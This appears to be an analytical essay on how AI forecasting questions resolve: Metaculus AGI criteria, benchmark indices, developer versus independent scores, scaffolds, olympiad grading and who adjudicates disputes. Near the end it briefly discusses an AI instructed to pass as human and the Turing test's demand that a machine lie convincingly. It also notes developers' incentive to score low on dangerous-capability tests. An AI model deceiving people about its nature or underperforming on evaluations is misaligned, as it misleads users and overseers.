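By late 2026 AI systems were proving research conjectures, so they could almost certainly score 600 on SAT mathematics. The harder condition to meet is the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data. Practice papers are common online, so a leading model was probably trained on more than ten, and if it was trained on fewer, outsiders couldn't confirm it.

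The clause was a sensible precaution in 2020, when a model might have got 600 points largely by memorising old papers. It lowers $P(C \mid \text{not } E)$, the chance that an incapable system meets the criterion. But it also makes $P(C \mid E)$ very small for any model trained in the usual way, and because a system must pass every test, the whole question has the same weakness. On a literal reading, the SAT may be a bigger obstacle than the game that Mollick's tally leaves open. The Winograd test is easier to settle, but a score on the original sentences might not count because the question requires a robust version.

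### Why an Atari game still matters

In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, the player explores an underground maze, collects keys and avoids traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback at first, which made the game a well-known challenge for AI researchers. In July 2017, Metaculus opened a separate question about it, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017). Its last estimate was June 2019.

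Specialised systems did learn the game, but with far more than 100 hours of practice. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the weakly general question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 because of GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind system that played Atari games. But neither system could do what the other did, and the unified clause was meant to exclude combining separate systems in this way.

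Since then developers have moved to language models, which they compare mainly on programming, mathematics and office work. When they use games, they tend to choose newer ones, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the player has to work out alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

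ARC-AGI-3's games wait for the player's next move, while Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game from 1984, requires well-timed jumps. A system that does very well on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore still fail to finish Montezuma's Revenge, though that would be a little surprising. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast got around the timing problem in Portal, a puzzle game, by using a modified tool that froze the game whenever Astra was thinking. The model finished after 3,336 tool calls. The recordings last about 24 hours with the pauses and about two hours without them.

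By either clock, a similar run of Montezuma's Revenge would take well under 100 hours, but it might still not count. The Portal setup gave Astra the player's position as well as screenshots, whereas Metaculus allows only visual input. Freezing the game may also not qualify as using "standard controls", and the text has no rule for a model that has already read a walkthrough.

Under an all-must-pass rule, the question resolves when the last of the four tests is passed, which can depend on whether anyone runs that test. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that somebody runs the game properly on a capable system. In the four-test example, the chance of detecting the capability then falls from 65.6% to 19.7%. Under a three-of-four rule, it falls only from 94.8% to 79.5%.

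### Where the question stands

When Manifold opened its market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus estimate was 18 October 2025. By late October 2025, it had moved to 17 October 2027. In July 2026, the question was still open on Metaculus, with an estimate of 3 September 2027. The expected date slipped by almost two years during a period of rapid progress, which suggests that the forecasters were reacting to the criteria rather than to the technology. One Manifold trader gave that reason for betting on No, citing the game and the unified-system requirement.

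Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), is about learning the game in under 30 minutes, 1/200 of the 100 hours allowed in the question on weakly general AI. In November 2025, forecasters estimated that this would happen on 29 April 2026, about a year and a half before the estimated date for weakly general AI. If both groups of forecasters were right, learning the game would not be the last requirement for weakly general AI to be met.

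There were 62 forecasters on the game and about 1,700 on weakly general AI, and the two groups may simply have disagreed. Or the larger group may have been worried about the SAT clause and the need for a single system. Some of them may have forecast their own idea of general AI without reading the criteria closely. Readers can't tell from a single published date which explanation is right, which is a drawback of any criterion with several parts. If Metaculus had opened a separate question for each test, readers could have seen which one the forecasters expected AI to pass last.

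### The stricter question

Metaculus also asks when the first "general" AI system will arrive, as distinct from the first "weakly general" one. The tests in this question need only be possible for some people, rather than easy for a typical graduate as in the "weakly general" question. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from March 2026.

The Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to try to expose the machine. These rules answer most of the objections to a test that consists of five minutes of small talk. The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. The other two tests are MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which the system must average 90%, and a programming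 benchmark.

This set of tests is better in one respect, because the tests have less in common. Memorising MMLU does not help a model fit a small plastic part into a car. A false pass on all four would require several separate failures, so the low rates in the table are more believable here than for four exams with answers on the web.

However, because of the robot test, an AI system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot arm would not resolve the question. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader means by "general". For people who use the question to predict when office jobs will be automated, its date is likely to be too late.

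One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the assembly task, whereas the weaker question requires a system that passes its Turing test "reliably". The Metaculus administrators must approve the Turing test's design, but the criterion doesn't limit the number of attempts, so an incapable system could pass by trying repeatedly, as it can under pass@k.

Requiring several benchmarks can also protect much less when a question accepts the developers' word that their system passed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces rules that allow a confident, credible statement from the developers to settle the question without a demonstration. A vote by a small panel can also settle it. An overconfident developer could therefore produce all four passes at once.

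In late October 2025 the estimate for the stricter question was June 2033, more than five years after the estimate for weakly general AI. By mid-March 2026 the stricter question's estimate had moved earlier, to September 2032.

### Merging scores into an index

A milestone based on an index can be reached before models pass every test, because every score contributes to the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so they wanted a scale that could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks.

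The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. It treats ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the pattern of scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar index to track the price of AI services, fits a model that in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}} = a_b(\theta_m - d_b) + \epsilon_{mb}$$

where $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The factor $a_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and $\epsilon_{mb}$ is whatever the rest doesn't explain. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. If several models take both of two benchmarks and score lower on one, that one must be harder. A new model that has taken only the harder one can then go on the same scale as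 the others.

Suppose that every $a_b$ is 1 and that three benchmarks have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. A model scores 88%, 50% and 12% on them. The logarithms of the odds are about 2, 0 and −2, and adding each benchmark's difficulty gives an ability of about 2 every time. If the developer games the hardest benchmark and raises the score from 12% to 50%, that benchmark alone implies an ability of 4, but the average of the three rises only to about 2.7. With 37 equally weighted benchmarks, the number in Epoch AI's index, the average would rise to about 2.05.

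The method can also help expose gaming. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the typical size of $\epsilon$ is 0.449. For a model whose expected score is 50%, that means an actual score between 39% and 61%. The gamed benchmark's deviation in the example is more than four times the typical size. Such a gap would give a resolver good reason to look more closely, though the model might just be unusually good at that kind of task.

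An index is much less protection against anything that raises many scores at once. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of errors that are separate for each benchmark, and $\tau$ the typical size of an error that all of them share. With $n$ benchmarks and $a_b = 1$, the variance of the estimated ability is

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Using more benchmarks reduces the error specific to any one test, but not the inflation shared by all of them. If every model trains on public test answers, the combined index will rise along with the individual scores. The index also uses only the tests a model has taken, so a developer that publishes four flattering results can shift its model's index score far more than a developer that publishes 37 results.

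Unlike the Metaculus tests, an index also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Epoch AI's index covers programming, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, so a model could reach a given value through large gains in mathematics and none in writing. An index is fine for a forecast about overall progress, but it isn't enough for a forecast about a system that can do everything.

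### What an index number means

*The Price of Intelligence* notes that the scale of such an index has an arbitrary origin and unit. That does no harm when someone compares two models, but a milestone needs a number that means something. Epoch AI fixes its scale with two models, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150, so the index for any other model is

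$$130 + 20 \times \frac{\theta_m - \theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}{\theta_{\text{GPT-5}} - \theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

A value of 170 therefore means "as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet". This is precise, but it doesn't show what the model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that METR ties its scale to how long tasks take people. Epoch AI's index has no such outside measure, so it can combine many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

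Thresholds don't carry over from one index to another either. *Frontier Lag* uses Epoch AI's index to study how academic papers represent AI capabilities, and repeats parts of the analysis with other scales. Its first two results kept their direction on an index from Artificial Analysis. But to keep its threshold at the same percentile, it had to use 5.0 points on that index and 94.7 on Arena's scale.

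Under this formula, a model's index can also change without anyone testing the model again. Suppose the two reference models are 2.0 units of ability apart and a newer model is 1.5 units above GPT-5, which gives it an index of 165. If Epoch AI corrects a benchmark and the estimated distance between the reference models grows to 2.2, the newer model falls to 163.6. A forecast that some model would reach 164 would go from true to false. The reference models stay at 130 and 150 by definition, so any revision changes only the other models' scores. The effect is largest for the models furthest from the reference points, which usually include the record-breaking models that settle milestone questions.

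A question writer can reduce this risk by ignoring later revisions, as Kalshi does in its coding contract. The writer can also explain roughly what a given index value would mean on a familiar test, because model ability and benchmark difficulty are measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it.

Freezing the whole method is harder because the benchmarks will saturate. If the question writer fixed the list of benchmarks and their difficulties on the day the question opens, no later revision could change the result. But over several years, the frozen index would have the same saturation problem that Ho and colleagues designed theirs to solve. *The Price of Intelligence* had to drop tests that no longer separated recent models before it could link older models to newer ones.

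## Whose test result should count?

The scores in an index often come from tests run by the company that made the model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed the technical reports of 40 models that anyone can download. Only eight of the reports included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, and eight reran the rival models under a single setup. When a report shows a new model beating an old one, part of the difference may therefore come from the test conditions.

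### How far apart the scores usually are

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
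| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But its standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so an inflation of two or three points in a single model would usually go undetected. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. The other seven developers' scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, with a standard error of about one point. This difference is small and could be due to chance.

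A trader on Manifold objected that developers are least likely to cheat on GPQA because it is about the simplest benchmark to check. This is a fair point, and a multiple-choice test also leaves little room for a clever scaffold.

The settings used to run a test can change the score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt or their temperature (how random the model's answers are). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several public programs for running GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's uses a temperature of 1.0 and gives the model no general instructions, while another uses 0.5 and tells the model that it is a helpful assistant.

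Two scores on the same benchmark can also cover different tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. To erase the lead, Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest. The missing tasks probably don't change which model scored higher, but they could easily move Fable's score across a threshold.

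### o3 on FrontierMath

The gaps can be much larger on tests where a model may use tools and think for a long time. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. On 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI published its own results for the released model, which scored about 10%. An article carried by BusinessGhana describes the two tests.

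| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version from before the release | The released version |
| Computing | "Aggressive" settings | Probably less |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's |
| Problems | 180, from November 2024 | 290, from February 2025 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score over 25% means at least 46 of the 180 problems. If the larger set contains the smaller one, a released model that solved the same 46 problems and none of the other 110 would still have scored 16%. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the amount of computing, the scaffold or luck, and no one can separate their effects using the published figures.

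The model certainly changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version, said that every released version of o3 used less computing than that one. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI's setup evidently mattered too, because its highest recorded score for o3, 18.7%, is nearly twice its April figure.

A forecast that o3 would score at least 20% was true by OpenAI's test and false by Epoch AI's. This doesn't mean anyone lied. OpenAI's lower December score, about 8%, was close to Epoch AI's result, but people remembered the higher score, 25%, which came from a system nobody could buy.

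Independent testing doesn't by itself ensure that the model tested is the one released. In December 2024, ARC Prize ran the early version of o3 on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, its first set of grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI never released the version that earned these scores either.

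### The traders' argument over 32%

OpenAI later reported that o3-mini had scored 32% on FrontierMath with OpenAI's own scaffold. Because of that figure, Manifold's first market on the best score of 2025 resolved to its top answer, 30–100%. In the comments on the next market, the trader bens asked why a developer's number should count at all, and another trader, Bayesian, defended it.

The best case for ignoring the 32% is that a benchmark score means little except in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI tests models in much the same way each time, so its figures show which model is better and how quickly models improve. OpenAI's figure was more than double Epoch AI's for the same model, so a series that included both would show a jump that no new model had caused. The trader compared OpenAI's result to that of a student who sits a university entrance exam with unlimited time and internet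 access, and keeps only the best of ten attempts. Developers also have a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't check what they did.

The best case for counting a result obtained with a scaffold is that people use the whole system, including the scaffold. If a better scaffold lets the same model do far more useful work, a test that leaves it out will miss the improvement. Bayesian guessed that OpenAI had let the model make many attempts and compare them without seeing the correct answer, much like the majority voting that the survey's organiser, Eli Lifland, considered fair. Hardly anyone dismisses AI's gold medals at the mathematical olympiad just because the systems worked on many solutions in parallel.

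For this question, the second argument is stronger. The survey question was about the best performance by any AI *system* and expressly allowed scaffolds, so one honest demonstration is enough to show that a result was possible. But the survey's wage limit also applied, so a resolver who wanted to count the 32% needed to know what the run had cost, and Bayesian was guessing even about the number of attempts. If the question had been about the pace of progress, Epoch AI's lower figure would have been the right one.

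The market named AI Digest as its only source, and its rules didn't cover a score that AI Digest had not ruled on. Bayesian acknowledged that Manifold might have to reverse the first market if AI Digest rejected the 32%. The survey eventually used Epoch AI's 40.7%, which also falls between 30% and 100%, so the early payout was correct. If progress had stopped in the spring, Manifold would have paid out on a number that AI Digest had not accepted.

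### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

A single evaluator can also publish two very different results. ARC Prize's standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 gives every model the same minimal scaffold, which lets the model write notes and carry them forward.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this setup understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long record. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

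ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. ARC Prize now publishes results for both its standard setup and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features a developer designed for its own model.

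In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A forecast that this model would reach 90% therefore resolves Yes or No depending on which setup the question specifies. If the question specifies neither, the resolver has to choose between two official scores from the same organisation.

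The perfect score cost $4,100, well within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, but the 70.3% cost $24,200 because a model that has to keep re-analyzing its position uses more computing. A question that required both the standard setup and the $10,000 limit would have no valid score for this model.

The amount of reasoning also affects scores, but mainly on the standard setup. When ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the provider adapter. On the standard setup, the model scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%).

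The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in attributing GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to the scaffold, because the model also improved a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3%, although that test used the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the hidden ones. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

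A forecaster could easily overestimate how much models have improved. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the setup used. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. Anyone who fits a trend to those scores is treating a change of scaffold as two months of progress.

### Who graded the olympiad papers

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, outsiders graded the AI systems' answers but didn't run the systems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported 35 points out of 42. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that olympiad coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI arranged its own panel. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, three former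 medallists graded each solution blind, and all three had to agree before OpenAI counted it.

The official grade mattered because 35 points was exactly the minimum for a gold medal, as Scientific American notes. If the official graders had taken one point off OpenAI's solutions for a gap in an argument, the result would have been silver. Google DeepMind's result isn't open to that doubt because it has a certificate. OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician can check them for gaps, which removes most of the doubt. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* who had read several of the solutions wrote that they seemed complete, though OpenAI's were oddly worded.

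Neither kind of grading could show how the proofs were produced. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisers could not validate the computing used, whether humans had been involved, or whether the results were reproducible. Google DeepMind's announcement ends with a similar caveat. OpenAI said its system had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet, and Google DeepMind said its system had kept to the time limit. Both statements may well be true, but they are self-reported.

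The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons when competing teams choose their own test method. Google DeepMind's system explored many solutions in parallel, and its instructions included general hints on olympiad problems. Students also get coaching, but they can't work through a problem many times at once and hand in the best attempt.

An official grade settled the forecast that "an AI will write solutions worth a gold medal" about as well as possible. Forecasts with conditions on how the AI worked were harder to settle. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, for example, required a system built before the contest and working under time controls. An official grade confirms neither condition, so a resolver had to take the developer's word for both.

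### What independent evaluators can't do

An independent evaluator may take money from the companies it tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and ARC Prize says five AI developers have donated to its development of ARC-AGI-3. Under ARC Prize's policy, donors have no say over what it tests or when it publishes, and anyone with a personal interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about that developer's models. A panel of academics reviews the policy, but not each result. These safeguards are sensible, but a forecaster still has to trust the people who apply them.

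Evaluators also choose what to test. ARC Prize normally tests a commercial service only if it earns more than $10 million a month, so a strong model from a small company may never get a verified score. Models from large companies can be missing too. In late November 2026, the results page had no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1.

Independent results can also arrive late. Epoch AI published its figure for o3 119 days after OpenAI's announcement because it had to wait for the model's release. ARC Prize promises to publish within 30 days of a model's release if it tested the model beforehand. The score for a model released on 10 December could therefore appear as late as 9 January, too late for a question that closes at the end of the year. Outsiders often can't test unreleased models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used unreleased systems at the olympiad, so a question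 that accepted only independent tests of public models would have excluded the year's best-known result in AI mathematics.

An evaluator may also underestimate what a model can do. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives a model up to a million tokens per problem, makes it answer once it has used 660,000, and stops any piece of Python code after 30 seconds. These limits make the scores comparable, but a developer can allow more tokens and time.

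The developer isn't always the better tester, though. Anthropic once noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* assumes this was because Anthropic did worse than METR at drawing out the model's abilities. That is a guess, but developers do have an incentive to get low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because low scores make a model easier to release.

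### Naming a source and a fallback

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run both the company's preferred setup and a standard one, and publish both numbers at launch. ARC Prize's pair of scores comes close to this. It gives readers more information, but a forecasting question still has to say which number decides it. A clause could read:

The result that counts should be the highest score that Epoch AI publishes by 31 January, on its standard setup, for a model on public sale by 31 December. If Epoch AI has not tested a model by then, the developer's score for that model should count, provided the developer has published the number of attempts, the problems used and the cost.

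The extra month allows for the delay, and the condition about public sale would have excluded the early version of o3. The fallback applies only when a test is missing. If it also applied when the developer disagreed with the result, OpenAI's 25% would have counted instead of Epoch AI's 10%.

Is it worth falling back on developers' scores if they are less reliable? Suppose the capability has a 30% chance of arriving, and the evaluator and the developer would each recognise it 90% of the time. The evaluator wrongly passes an incapable system 10% of the time, and the developer 25% of the time. The evaluator has a 60% chance of finishing its test before the deadline, whether or not the system is capable.

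| Rule | Capable system gets a Yes | Incapable system gets a Yes | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's score only | 90% | 25% | 20.5% |
| Evaluator's score only, with No if there is none | 54% | 6% | 18.0% |
| Evaluator's score, then the developer's | 90% | 16% | 14.2% |

The fallback does best here, but that depends on the starting probability. Write $p$ for the chance that the capability has arrived, $h$ for the chance that the developer's test recognises it, and $g$ for the chance that the developer's test passes an incapable system. When the evaluator's test is missing, using the developer's score gives fewer wrong verdicts than an automatic No only if

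$$p\,h > (1-p)\,g$$

With $h = 0.9$ and $g = 0.25$, this holds when $p$ is above about 22%. For an unlikely breakthrough, such as one forecasters give a 5% chance, most Yes verdicts from the fallback would be false, so the question writer would do better to wait for the independent test.

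## Who should rule when the criteria do not settle the matter?

A fallback clause covers only the problems its writer foresaw. AI questions produce many others, and someone has to rule on them. In 2019 the forecasters Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber started the AI Forecasting Resolution Council for this purpose. Its members were AI researchers who would volunteer their judgement to any forecasting project that needed a ruling.

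### The Othello program nobody built

The council's founders gave an example of a forecast that was right about the technology but still failed. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. By 2020 this was very plausibly within reach, because DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess and Go that way. But according to the founders, nobody had bothered to build such a program for Othello, so on a strict reading the forecast was wrong.

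A good forecaster in 2000 would therefore have spent most of her time on whether anyone would apply the technology to Othello, rather than on whether the technology would arrive. If she gave it a 95% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance that anyone would then apply it to Othello, she should have forecast 9.5%, which a reader would have mistaken for deep pessimism about AI.

The council's remedy was to have experts vote on whether they were more than 95% confident that someone with the AI technology of 2020 and a stated budget could create the program. The result would no longer depend on whether anyone cared about Othello.

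This repair makes the forecast partly about what a group of experts will believe, and they may all overlook a difficulty that running the experiment would reveal. The 95% bar reduces that risk, but it also means that a question can resolve No when the experts think the capability probably exists, for example if they put the probability at 90%.

Expert panels also take a lot of their members' time. The founders wanted at least five members, who would meet about once a quarter and vote by simple majority. They expected each batch of questions to take a member between five and nine hours, including overheads, or 25 to 45 hours for a panel of five. Members would receive a symbolic fee and would not have to give reasons for their votes. Not requiring reasons keeps the work manageable, but it leaves a forecaster who loses with no explanation to help predict how the panel will rule next time.

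The founders had three other kinds of question in mind. The first concerns similarity. For example, if later systems play a changed version of Dota 2, the video game that OpenAI Five played, someone has to decide how the results compare. The second concerns the definition of terms, such as how much knowledge programmers may build into a system before it no longer counts as having learned from scratch. The third concerns valuation and asks directly for an opinion, such as how plausible a research plan will look to a named evaluator in three years.

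Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, doubts that a writer could avoid all this with better definitions. A colleague of his knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Their own attempt to define a "leading lab" required the lab to have done a training run, within the past two years, at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever. That is far more precise than "leading", but someone must still estimate the computing power used. The estimate depends on good records of the largest training runs, which developers may stop disclosing.

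The council seems to have stopped operating. Its founders planned the first round of membership to last about a year, and by 2023 people who wrote AI questions were again saying that somebody would need to provide a resolution council. Sempere doesn't discuss what happened to it, but he says forecasting projects often end once their main person leaves. Such dependence on one person is a serious weakness in a body that may have to rule on a question ten years after it opens.

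### Who decides, and what could sway them

Most questions get their rulings in one of seven ways.

| Who rules | What could sway the ruling | Where a loser can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The question's author | The author's own bets or opinions | To the author again, or to the platform |
| The author and two experts | The author's choice of experts | No appeal unless the rules add one |
| Platform staff | The company's business interests | To the same company |
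| The bettors | Money or pride | To nobody, unless they named an arbiter |
| A committee fixed in advance | Ties between members and bettors | To the committee itself |
| Token holders | Their own bets, and fear of voting with the minority | To the platform, which rarely intervenes |
| Language models | Errors that several models share | To a person, if someone pays for a check |

Letting a question's author rule alone is quick and free. In Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), the author promised to read "publicly accessible" leniently and to follow the ruling on a better-known market where possible. The question resolved No on 29 July, within days of the Olympiad. Saying in advance how one will read a vague term takes little effort and makes favouritism easier to spot.

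Adding experts helps less than one might expect if the question's author picks them. Disputes over the question about weakly general AI go to a majority vote of the author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him", according to Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. If each expert independently has an even chance of disagreeing with the author, both will disagree and outvote him only 25% of the time, so he wins the other 75%. He wins more often if he picks people who think as he does.

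The platform's staff can decide, as they do at Kalshi. They can rule on thousands of questions consistently, and the company has a reputation to protect. But their employer earns money from the traders on both sides, and anyone who complains about a ruling is complaining to the party that made it.

An organiser can reduce a conflict of interest by giving up the reward, as Eli Lifland did by staying anonymous on the 2025 AI Digest leaderboard. But this does not remove the conflict if the organiser's colleagues also compete. Lifland chose the scoring method, and three of his colleagues competed under their own names, finishing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to AI Futures Project. There is no sign that he favoured them, and most of the resolutions came from published figures.

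### Bets that the bettors settle

In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky put the chance by 2025 at over 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. They staked credibility rather than money. If an AI won gold by then, Yudkowsky would earn $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit of credit for having given the event twice the probability Christiano did. If none did, Christiano would earn only $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit.

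A Manifold market on the bet would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader rightly objected in the comments that this tilted the market towards Yes. If the true answer is No and each man has an independent 10% chance of wrongly saying Yes, the market has a 19% chance of resolving wrongly. Requiring both to agree would cut that to 1%, but then a stubborn loser could block a correct Yes. The best evidence is an admission from the person it hurts, in this case Christiano.

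Christiano's statement on Manifold before the 2025 contest is a good example of how a resolver can fill gaps in the criteria in advance. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If the grading remained uncertain, he would resolve the question to his own probability that the answers deserved gold. A company could not prepare a hundred systems and report whichever one won. If nobody would disclose how long a system had run, and its design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume that it had exceeded the time limit. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would give it the benefit of the doubt about changes made after seeing the problems, but less so after a longer delay.

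Yudkowsky and Christiano had not quite agreed on what they were betting on. Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the Olympiad. Christiano thought the difference was worth about two percentage points, and added that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on the looser version, they would have been predicting different events. The difference didn't matter in the end, because Christiano accepted that July's gold-level results met the condition. The market resolved Yes on 9 December.

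Bettors who expect to disagree about the result can appoint a committee to decide it. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the proceeds going to charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules for a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their delegates, are two of the members, and those two choose a third with a middle position. If a bettor is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints someone who shares that bettor's views.

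The committee picks three judges and three human participants. Each judge spends two hours chatting by text with each of the humans and with the computer. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for how human it seems must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

These rules solve the Othello problem because they schedule a last test for 2029 even if nobody else is interested. But they still require an AI that will pretend to be human. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules. That seems too strong, since a page of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 pass as a person for five minutes. Forecasters weren't very worried either, and in late 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning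 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett, 2020).

The committee will still have real decisions to make. Kurzweil and Kapor thought harder about their rules than almost anyone who writes AI questions, but they didn't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. A machine that fools each judge 30% of the time, independently, has about a 22% chance of fooling at least two of three judges in one trial. In a session of three trials, its chance of passing is about 52% if it needs only one good trial and about 1% if it needs three. The ranking requirement would lower all of these chances.

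### When token holders vote

Holders of a token called UMA settle Polymarket's disputes. Someone proposes an answer, and it stands unless another person puts down a deposit and challenges it. If the challenges continue, token holders vote, and those who own more tokens get more weight. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty. In theory, according to Astral Codex Ten, everybody tries to vote with the majority, and the truth is the most obvious answer for strangers to converge on. Token holders also want people to trust the system, because otherwise their tokens lose value.

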